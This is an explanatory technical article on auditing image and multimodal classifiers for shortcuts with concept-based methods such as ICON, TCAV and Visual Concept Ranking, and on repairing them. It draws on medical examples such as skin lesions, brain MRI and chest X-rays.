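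### The simulation

To test ICON, the researchers generated small images of coloured shapes from a known causal graph. They defined 100 concepts, of which only 15 influenced the image. Two of these also influenced the outcome, so they could serve as shortcuts. Another 60 concepts had no influence on the image but had a correlation of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 with one of the 15. The researchers trained 90 networks, covering six versions of the graph, five sets of layer widths and three training seeds.

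The true importance of a concept was the share of a layer's variance that came from changing that concept in the graph. The error was half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means no agreement. Each method received 500 images and 30 of the concepts. The table gives the median errors at the last three layers.

| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
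|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the logit | 0.34 | 0.52 (each concept alone) |
| One layer before the logit | 0.22 | 0.39 (loss when removed) |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 (loss when removed) |

ICON's advantage came largely from ignoring concepts with no influence. When the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear classifiers gave these concepts grew 8- to 12-fold, while the importance ICON gave them grew by a factor of at most 1.2. ICON also needed fewer images. At the layer before the logit, its error levelled off at about 250 images, while the removal rule needed about 5,000 to reach the same error.

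An error of 0.34 still means that about a third of the total importance went to the wrong concepts. The simulation also suits ICON in two ways. First, the researchers defined the truth as a share of variance, which is what ICON estimates, and they acknowledge that part of the error of TCAV and linear classifiers reflects their different scales. Second, the 15 concepts that influence the image were independent of one another, so the simulation does not test the case where ICON's allocation rule is most likely to fail, in which two correlated concepts both have an influence.

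### The inserted microscope

The researchers then tested ICON on photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC 2019 collection. They inserted the outline of a microscope lens into 0%, 10% and so on up to 90% of the melanoma images, and trained a VGG-16 network on each of the ten versions. Inserting the lens into the test images in the same way raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points for the network trained on the 10% version and by 7.0 points for the one trained on the 90% version. This confirms that the networks learned the shortcut more strongly as more of the melanoma training images contained the lens.

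ICON reproduced this order. On one set of test images, with the lens in 10% of the melanomas, the lens's share of the explained variance at the logits rose from about 0 in the clean network to 43% in the most affected one. Early layers encoded the lens in both the clean network and the one trained with 40%, since it was visible in the images. It disappeared four layers before the logits in the clean network but remained through to the logits in the affected one.

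The next tests looked for false alarms. The researchers audited the clean network with test images in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens less than 1% in the last two layers throughout, whereas the share from linear classifiers rose to as much as 12%. They also added a timestamp, which no network had seen in training, to images with the lens. In the network trained with 40%, ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%. TCAV gave it about 9% with a difference of means and between 0.5 and 11% with classifier normals. (TCAV was at a disadvantage here, because sign counts saturate at the logits.)

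These results support using ICON to screen out false alarms, but its rule gives all shared variance to the stronger variable, so it can also miss a real shortcut. Suppose a melanoma logit is 1.2Y + M, where Y is the correct diagnosis and M is the lens, both scaled to the same spread, so that the lens matters almost as much as the diagnosis. The table gives the share that ICON's rule assigns to the lens.

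| Correlation between lens and melanoma | Logit 1.2Y + M | Logit Y + 1.2M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 29% | 71% |
| 0.94 | 2.5% | 97.5% |

At a correlation of 0.94, a small change in the weights can shift the lens's measured contribution from almost nothing to almost everything. An auditor could therefore pass one network and fail another that depends on the lens nearly as much. Sampling noise could have the same effect, since it can determine which variable goes first. The researchers measured the lens in their affected networks only at a correlation of 0.30, so their tests don't rule out this problem. An auditor should choose test images in which the suspected shortcut has little correlation with the outcome.

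### Are variance shares comparable?

Scores that are shares of 100% can still measure different things. The researchers call ICON's scores comparable across layers because the explained and unexplained shares always add up to 100%, whatever the layer's width. But in a hypothetical layer of ten neurons, nine carry grass and one carries stripes. The two concepts are independent, and the zebra logit uses only the stripes neuron. If we compute the shares without the logit, grass accounts for 90% of the layer's variance and stripes for 10%, even though the logit depends entirely on stripes.

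Replacing the stripes neuron with nine copies, each with a ninth of the original outgoing weight, raises the share of stripes from 10% to 50% without changing the network's outputs. By Karasan's criterion, the share therefore doesn't describe what the network computes.

Trained networks show similar mismatches. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two features of 32 binary inputs, each with its own output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks computed both without error on new examples, but the easy feature explained far more of the variance in the layer before the outputs than the hard one did. Features common in the training data also explained more variance than equally difficult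 rare ones.

Lampinen and colleagues checked that the network used both features by moving the activations along each feature's difference of means. They could reverse either answer without affecting the other, and the hard feature needed a much smaller step. A ranking by sensitivity per unit of distance would therefore tend to put the hard feature first, while a ranking by variance would put the easy one first. *Representation biases* (2025) adds that features with little variance may be difficult to find unless the analyst already knows what to look for. ICON's stopping rule adds to this difficulty because it can drop a concept that accounts for less than about 1% of the explained variance.

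The bias also differs between architectures. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape. At the last pooling layer, colour explained the most variance in convolutional networks without residual connections (links that skip layers), while shape explained the most in ResNets, which have these connections. When the images contained three objects and the task included comparing them, colour and texture explained more variance than shape in both kinds of network. Someone who measured dependence by share of variance could report that ResNets depend more on shape, although both kinds of network had to report all three properties.

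The next table shows how much the true shares change with depth in the version of ICON's simulation where only the two shortcuts influenced what the networks could predict.

| Layer | Shortcut 1 | Shortcut 2 | 13 concepts unrelated to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the logit | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| One layer before the logit | 35% | 18% | 46% |
| Logit | 77% | 21% | 2% |

A perfect estimate at the first of these layers would assign 84% to concepts that hardly affect the output. Comparing only the two shortcuts doesn't solve the problem, because the first shortcut's share is about twice the second's in the hidden layers and almost four times the second's at the logit.

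The unexplained part also differs between layers. In the skin-lesion networks, it was about 80% or more in every hidden layer, but about 55% at the logits of the clean network and 42% at the logits of the network trained with 40%. The researchers rescaled the explained part to 100% for their main comparisons, so a rescaled share of 10% is at most about 2% of the total variance in a hidden layer, but 4.5% at the clean network's logits and 5.8% at the 40% network's logits.

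At the output, a concept's share of the variance reflects how much the output depends on the concept, but it also depends on how often the concept occurs in the test images, and it does not show whether the concept raises or lowers the output. A network whose logit barely varies can also have the same shares as one whose logit varies greatly. The skin-lesion figures cover the logits of all the diagnoses together, so an auditor interested in melanoma should compute the share for the melanoma logit alone.

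Following a concept through the layers is still useful when two networks have the same architecture and process the same images, as in the microscope test. If the concept fades in one network and persists in the other, the auditor has good reason to investigate. The researchers recommend confirming ICON's findings with separate tests, as they did in their brain-imaging audits.

### How to rank correlated concepts

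A concept's gap effect is the difference between two averages of ḡ · a, where ḡ is the average gradient over the photographs of a class and a is the activation of a probe image. To estimate the gap effects of several concepts jointly, an analyst can fit a linear regression that predicts ḡ · a from all the concept labels. Each coefficient estimates the effect of one concept while the other listed concepts stay the same. Unlike a share, the coefficient keeps its sign and is in units of the output.

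In the three-colour example, the analyst would leave out one colour as the reference. With green as the reference, the coefficients are 0 for red and −2 for blue, so the misleading +1 for red disappears.

If two concepts have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimate is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. This factor is 1.6 at a correlation of 0.6 and 10 at 0.95. The analyst should therefore resample the images many times and check how often the two concepts change order. Comparing their separate confidence intervals is less informative because the errors in the two estimates are correlated.

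If the order keeps changing, the two concepts should share a rank. The analyst can still report how much variance they explain together, because this total doesn't depend on how it is divided between them. For the neuron 3A + 2B, A and B together explain 100% of the variance, whether B's part is 13% or 42%. Separating the two concepts requires new images, such as lesion photographs with the ruler removed and the border unchanged.

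## Using sensitivity profiles to find faults

A ranking of concepts doesn't show which dependences are faults. A melanoma classifier may depend equally on irregular borders and on rulers, but only the ruler is a shortcut, meaning a concept that predicts the label in the training data without being a sound basis for the decision. To find shortcuts, an auditor has to decide what the profile should look like and investigate departures from it:

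1. Before computing any scores, list the concepts the task should use and those it should not, with the expected direction of each effect.
2. Compute the sensitivity profile, keeping only concepts whose vectors pass the checks on held-out examples.
3. Compute the same profile for a reference, which can be a clean network (one trained without the suspected shortcut), an earlier checkpoint (a state saved during training) or another architecture.
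4. Pick out the concepts that depart from the list, or that differ from the reference by more than training seeds do.
5. Confirm each suspicion with a test that doesn't use the concept vector, and only then change the network.

The choice of reference network depends on the question. Comparing a network with a clean one isolates the effect of the training data, and comparing it with an earlier checkpoint helps show when the dependence arose. If another architecture trained on the same data has the same anomaly, the data are the likely cause.

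For the first step, *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) offers useful criteria, written for networks that compute a set of concepts and then combine them with weights. The concepts should be meaningful, simple, roughly independent and together sufficient to determine the right answer. The weights should rank the concepts by their relevance to the task and be close to zero for irrelevant ones. Bontempelli and colleagues check the concepts before they correct the weights. An auditor should do the same, because a high score for "ruler" is not a fault if the vector represents something else.

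### One profile from start to finish

In an invented example, a hospital retrains its melanoma classifier after adding photographs from a second clinic. The auditor expects irregular borders and multiple colours to raise the log-odds of melanoma, and expects ink markings, rulers and hairs to have no effect. The auditor compares the retrained classifier with five copies of the old version, trained with different seeds. The table gives the gap effects in log-odds at the last block.

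| Concept | Expected effect | Old version, mean | Old version, standard deviation | New version | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular border | Positive | 1.4 | 0.22 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Multiple colours | Positive | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Ink marking | None | 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.3 | 7.3 |
| Ruler | None | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hair | None | 0.0 | 0.15 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

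When an analyst compares one network with the mean of n others, the standard error of the difference is s√(1 + 1/n), where s is the standard deviation between seeds. For ink it is 0.15 × √1.2 = 0.16, so the difference of 1.2 is 7.3 standard errors. With five reference networks and a Bonferroni correction for five concepts, the threshold is 4.6 standard errors, which only ink exceeds.

Rulers are also suspicious because they have about the same effect in both versions, when the auditor expected them to have none. The auditor would have missed this by only comparing the new version with the old one, because a fault in both produces no difference between them.

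To test the suspicions, the auditor paints ink beside 200 lesions and, as a control, marks of the same size in a skin-like colour. Ink raises the log-odds of melanoma by 1.1 in the new version and 0.1 in the old one, while the control marks raise them by 0.1 in both. An increase of 1.1 triples the odds, so adding ink raises a predicted melanoma probability of 20% to 43%. Pasting in a ruler changes the log-odds by less than 0.1 in either version.

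The ink shortcut is therefore real, but the ruler score needs another explanation. Suppose doctors tend to lay rulers beside large lesions, and size is a legitimate sign of melanoma. The ruler vector would then point partly towards size. When the auditor matches the examples with and without rulers by lesion size, the gap effect of rulers falls from 0.6 to 0.1. An auditor who skipped the test might have removed the ruler vector from the network, along with useful information about size.

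The auditor then finds that the second clinic marks suspicious lesions before a biopsy, so ink is common in its melanoma photographs and rare in its other photographs. After retraining on data in which ink is equally common in both classes, the gap effect of ink is 0.2 and painted ink raises the log-odds by only 0.1.

### Two audits of brain scans

*ICON decomposition* reports two audits that follow most of these steps, using its shares of variance as the profile. The two audited networks process MRI scans from UK Biobank, a large health study of middle-aged and older volunteers. The profile covered 30 concepts, including sex, income, health, cognitive tests and scanner settings, as well as the correct answer.

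One network, a 3D ResNet-18, was 60.0% accurate at distinguishing people who binge drink at least weekly from people who never do, compared with 50% for guessing. The share of variance explained by sex grew from the earliest layer to the output, where sex explained more than any other concept. Once ICON had accounted for sex, the drinking label explained essentially no additional variance. The recoverability results were less clear because they also pointed to the drinking label, body mass index and past addiction.

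The researchers then trained a different architecture on the same data, and sex dominated again, which suggests that the shortcut came from the data. When they retrained the ResNet on a similarly sized sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy was only 53.3%.

A calculation supports their diagnosis. In the original sample, sex and drinking had a correlation of 0.23. If both are split about evenly, guessing the label from sex alone is right (1 + 0.23)/2 = 61.5% of the time. A network that had learned to predict only sex could therefore reach 60.0% accuracy.

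It is unclear whether the scans also contain a faint sign of binge drinking. With about 1,200 held-out participants, the standard error of the accuracy is 1.4 percentage points, so 53.3% is 2.3 standard errors above guessing. ICON would hardly detect such a weak signal, because the answers of a network with 53.3% accuracy correlate with the label at about 0.07, which means the label explains less than half a percent of their variance. Retraining also produces a new network, so measuring the original network's accuracy separately among men and women would test its dependence on sex more directly.

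The other network predicted a person's age from the scan, with an average error of 2.89 years. Researchers hope to use the *brain-age gap*, the difference between predicted and actual age, as a sign of disease. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the prediction to age and less than 1% to the other concepts together, and left about 22% unexplained.

The researchers took the five concepts other than age that ICON ranked highest, and the five that were most recoverable from the prediction. Two concepts were on both lists, which left eight to test. In the table, recoverability ranges from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect recovery).

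| Concept | ICON share | Recoverability | Change in error (years) | Dependence beyond age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the scan | 0.4% | 0.001 | Not testable | Yes |
| Reaction time | 0.1% | 0.082 | +0.010 | Yes |
| Frequency of alcohol use | 0.1% | 0.007 | −0.031 | Yes |
| Scanner table position | 0.1% | 0.000 | −0.069 | No |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.1% | 0.072 | +0.038 | No |
| Household income | 0.0% | 0.072 | +0.024 | No |
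| Sex | 0.0% | 0.108 | −0.002 | No |
| Employment status | 0.0% | 0.360 | Not testable | No |

To measure the change in error, the researchers drew two groups of participants with the same spread of ages. In one group, the concept was uncorrelated with age. If the network used the concept as a stand-in for age, its error should be larger in that group. None of the six changes was significant. The last column shows whether the prediction was still associated with the concept after the researchers accounted for age and the other seven concepts. The three concepts that passed this test were ICON's top three.

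Income, sex and employment status made the list only because they were recoverable, and neither test supported them. Employment status is a legitimate correlate of age that can look like bias. Retired people are older, so when the network predicts age correctly, its output also allows a good guess at whether someone has retired.

The evidence is weaker for some concepts. The youngest age groups contained no retired people, so the researchers couldn't build the comparison groups for employment status, and only one test covers that concept. For income, the p-value of the association was 0.011, not far above the corrected threshold of 0.006.

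The audit also reveals little about the brain-age gap. The gap depends largely on the 23% of the prediction's variance that age doesn't explain, and ICON could assign almost none of that to a concept. The scan date accounts for 0.4% of the total variance but nearly 2% of this remainder. Anyone who wants to use the gap as a sign of disease should audit the gap directly instead of the predicted age.

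The researchers also compared checkpoints of the brain-age network. Early in training, head position in the scanner dominated the small share that ICON could explain, but age replaced it as training went on. An auditor who examined only an early checkpoint would have reported a fault that later disappeared.

### Searching for shortcuts that nobody listed

A large unexplained share can indicate that a concept is missing from the list, but not which one. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) address this by testing a very long list of concepts in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*. Large multimodal models take images and text as input and answer in text. The researchers examined three OpenFlamingo models with 3, 4 and 9 billion parameters. These are small, open models from 2023, so current models may not have the same shortcuts. The method needs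 gradients, so outsiders can't use it on models they can only query.

Visual Concept Ranking starts with up to 20,000 common English words, plus medical terms added by the researchers. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, measures how well each image matches each word. For each word, a penalised linear regression predicts these measurements from the audited model's activations, and the regression weights, scaled to length one, become the concept vector. The word's score is the average sensitivity of an answer's log probability to that vector, where the answer might be "malignant". The researchers repeat the process with resampled images and keep the words whose average score differs significantly from zero after a Bonferroni correction for the whole list. As with the original TCAV test, more repetitions can make a tiny score significant.

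The first test of the method used artificial images and models trained to rely on features such as colour or shape to different degrees. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the scores correlated at 0.53 with the measured effects of the features. The correlation was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features, but the method failed for left against right and top against bottom.

In a harder test, one feature counted against the label in training but accompanied it in the probe images. The method gave this feature the correct sign 92% of the time, compared with 18% for correlating OpenCLIP's measurements with the model's answers. The result slightly overstates the method's accuracy because the researchers chose some words after seeing which ones scored highest, such as "loops" and "spots" for hollow and filled shapes.

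The medical audit began when the researchers noticed that adding solved examples to the 3-billion-parameter model's prompt made it better at recognising malignant lesions on dark skin and worse on light skin. They computed four profiles, one for each combination of skin tone and prompt, so the same model with a different prompt served as the reference. "Tattoo" or "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) was among the top concepts in every profile except the one for light skin with examples in the prompt.

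Most of the images that best matched these two concepts showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for a biopsy, not tattoos or bleeding. Janizek and colleagues therefore predicted that ink would raise the probability of "malignant" in the same three cases and not in the fourth. They added four purple dots to artificial images of healthy skin, and the model responded as predicted.

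Predicting a pattern across four cases is much more convincing than predicting a single effect. But the skin had no lesion, so the model may have treated the dots as lesions. Adding ink beside real lesions, with dots of another colour as a control, would rule this out.

In the 4-billion-parameter model, the words that lowered the probability of "malignant" included "collar", "neck", "teeth" and "hair". The matching images showed faces and scalps. The model also gave "malignant" a lower probability for artificial images with a face or scalp in the background than for images of plain skin, so it might miss cancers in these places. However, pictures of faces differ from close-ups of skin in framing and distance too, which could explain some of the drop. Body location could be legitimate evidence if malignant lesions were rarer on the face and scalp, so the auditor should decide beforehand whether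 the task may use it.

The same model had to tell normal from abnormal chest X-rays, and "wiring" was among its top concepts. The matching images showed pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, which indicate that a doctor already considered the patient ill. The model may have used these wires as a sign of abnormality, but the researchers did not edit any X-rays to test this.

The words offer clues to a model's behavior but don't explain it. When the largest model had to distinguish fish from golf balls, the top-25 word lists for the two classes included "freshwater" and "putting", but also "syrian" and "acura". An auditor therefore has to look at the matching images, name the concept properly and test it.

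### Repairing the network

A network that relies on a confirmed shortcut needs repair, but a repair can improve the network's explanations more than its decisions. In *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, Gupta and Narayanan (2024) separate methods that make networks easier to interpret from methods that make them work better on new data, and find that most research is on interpretability. To judge a repair, the auditor needs to test the network on inputs where the shortcut no longer helps.

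*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compares five repairs in this way. Two of them use a concept vector v of length one for the shortcut. P-ClArC replaces the part of each activation a that lies along v with its average in images without the shortcut:

a′ = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v,

where z is the mean activation of those images. The later layers can then undergo further training. RR-ClArC leaves the activations alone and adds a penalty to the training objective, in its basic form

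loss = classification loss + λ(g · v)²,

where g is the gradient and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This trains the network to have a low sensitivity to the shortcut.

The other three repairs don't use concept vectors. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of images from every combination of class and shortcut. Group DRO gives more weight to the combinations with the largest errors. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) generates altered images that change the network's answer. A teacher then picks the images whose true class has not changed, and the network trains on them with the correct label.

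The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on each of nine datasets in which a shortcut was correlated with the class. In one, smiling faces usually had a bolder watermark. Eight of the datasets had only 1,000 images, and the rarest combinations of class and shortcut had eight training images each.

The next table averages the published results over the datasets. Each result is the average accuracy, in percent, over the four combinations of class and shortcut. The automatic labels come from a program that groups images by their heat maps to guess which ones contain the shortcut.

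| Repair | Nine datasets, true labels | Five datasets, true labels | Same five, automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 68.8 | 69.6 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 77.6 | 74.3 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 79.1 | 75.8 |
| CFKD (needs no shortcut labels) | 84.1 | 85.0 | 85.0 |

With true labels, the two repairs based on concept vectors clearly helped on average and beat Deep Feature Reweighting and Group DRO, but individual results varied widely. On tissue images where the hospital's colour cast partly predicted cancer, removing the concept vector raised accuracy from 75.4% to 81.5%, while the sensitivity penalty left it at 75.1%. The researchers started from a single trained network for each dataset, so small differences between repairs may not hold for another seed.

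Getting labels is the main obstacle in practice. An audit needs a probe set of perhaps a few hundred labelled images. A repair also requires labels showing which training images contain the shortcut, including the few that break the usual pattern, and users rarely have these. The automatic method gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and in the worst group only 20% of the labels were correct. It failed entirely when the shortcut was gender in a task about blond hair. The results in the last column of the table are optimistic because they leave out the datasets on which the labelling failed.

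Some of these failures revealed concepts that were not on the researchers' list. In the tissue images, the program grouped photographs by a black bar that covered part of the picture and appeared in only one class. In the portraits, it grouped them by background colour. An auditor could add such concepts to the list and test them.

CFKD doesn't need shortcut labels, but it needs a reliable teacher. In the study, the teacher was a network trained on balanced data. Users without the labels to balance their data couldn't train such a network. A human expert acting as the teacher instead would have to judge four generated images for every original one.

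Choosing a repair's settings is also unreliable when there are few labelled exceptions. In most of the datasets, the rarest combinations had only two validation images each. Even in a larger dataset of ovarian follicles, the researchers' rule selected a classifier's normal vector for P-ClArC, which scored 76.6% on new images, while a vector based on means would have scored 81.1% with otherwise identical settings. With automatic labels, the sensitivity penalty lowered the follicle classifier's score from 72.5% before the repair to 68.8%.

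### A better profile with the same behaviour

The sensitivity penalty also makes the network harder to audit. It trains the network to have a low score for one vector, so a low score afterwards is no evidence that the shortcut is gone. The network may still use the shortcut through another direction, or respond to large changes in the concept but not to small ones.

Bontempelli and colleagues describe a simple case in which a network has to recognise images containing either a green circle or a pink triangle, but every such image in the training data also contains a yellow square. The network can learn two concepts for this class, and it uses one of them for the square. If the trainer penalises that concept, the network can relearn the square as the other one. The penalised concept's score improves, but the network still relies on yellow squares. Bontempelli and colleagues therefore propose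 a penalty that remains valid when the learned concepts change during training.

People can also manipulate concept scores deliberately.

After a repair, the auditor should recompute the concept vectors and the whole profile, in case the network now relies on another concept instead of the shortcut. It is more important to repeat the test that confirmed the fault, using images that were not used in the repair. In the melanoma example, the ink score of 0.2 after retraining would be little evidence of a successful repair if painted ink still raised the log-odds by 1.1.
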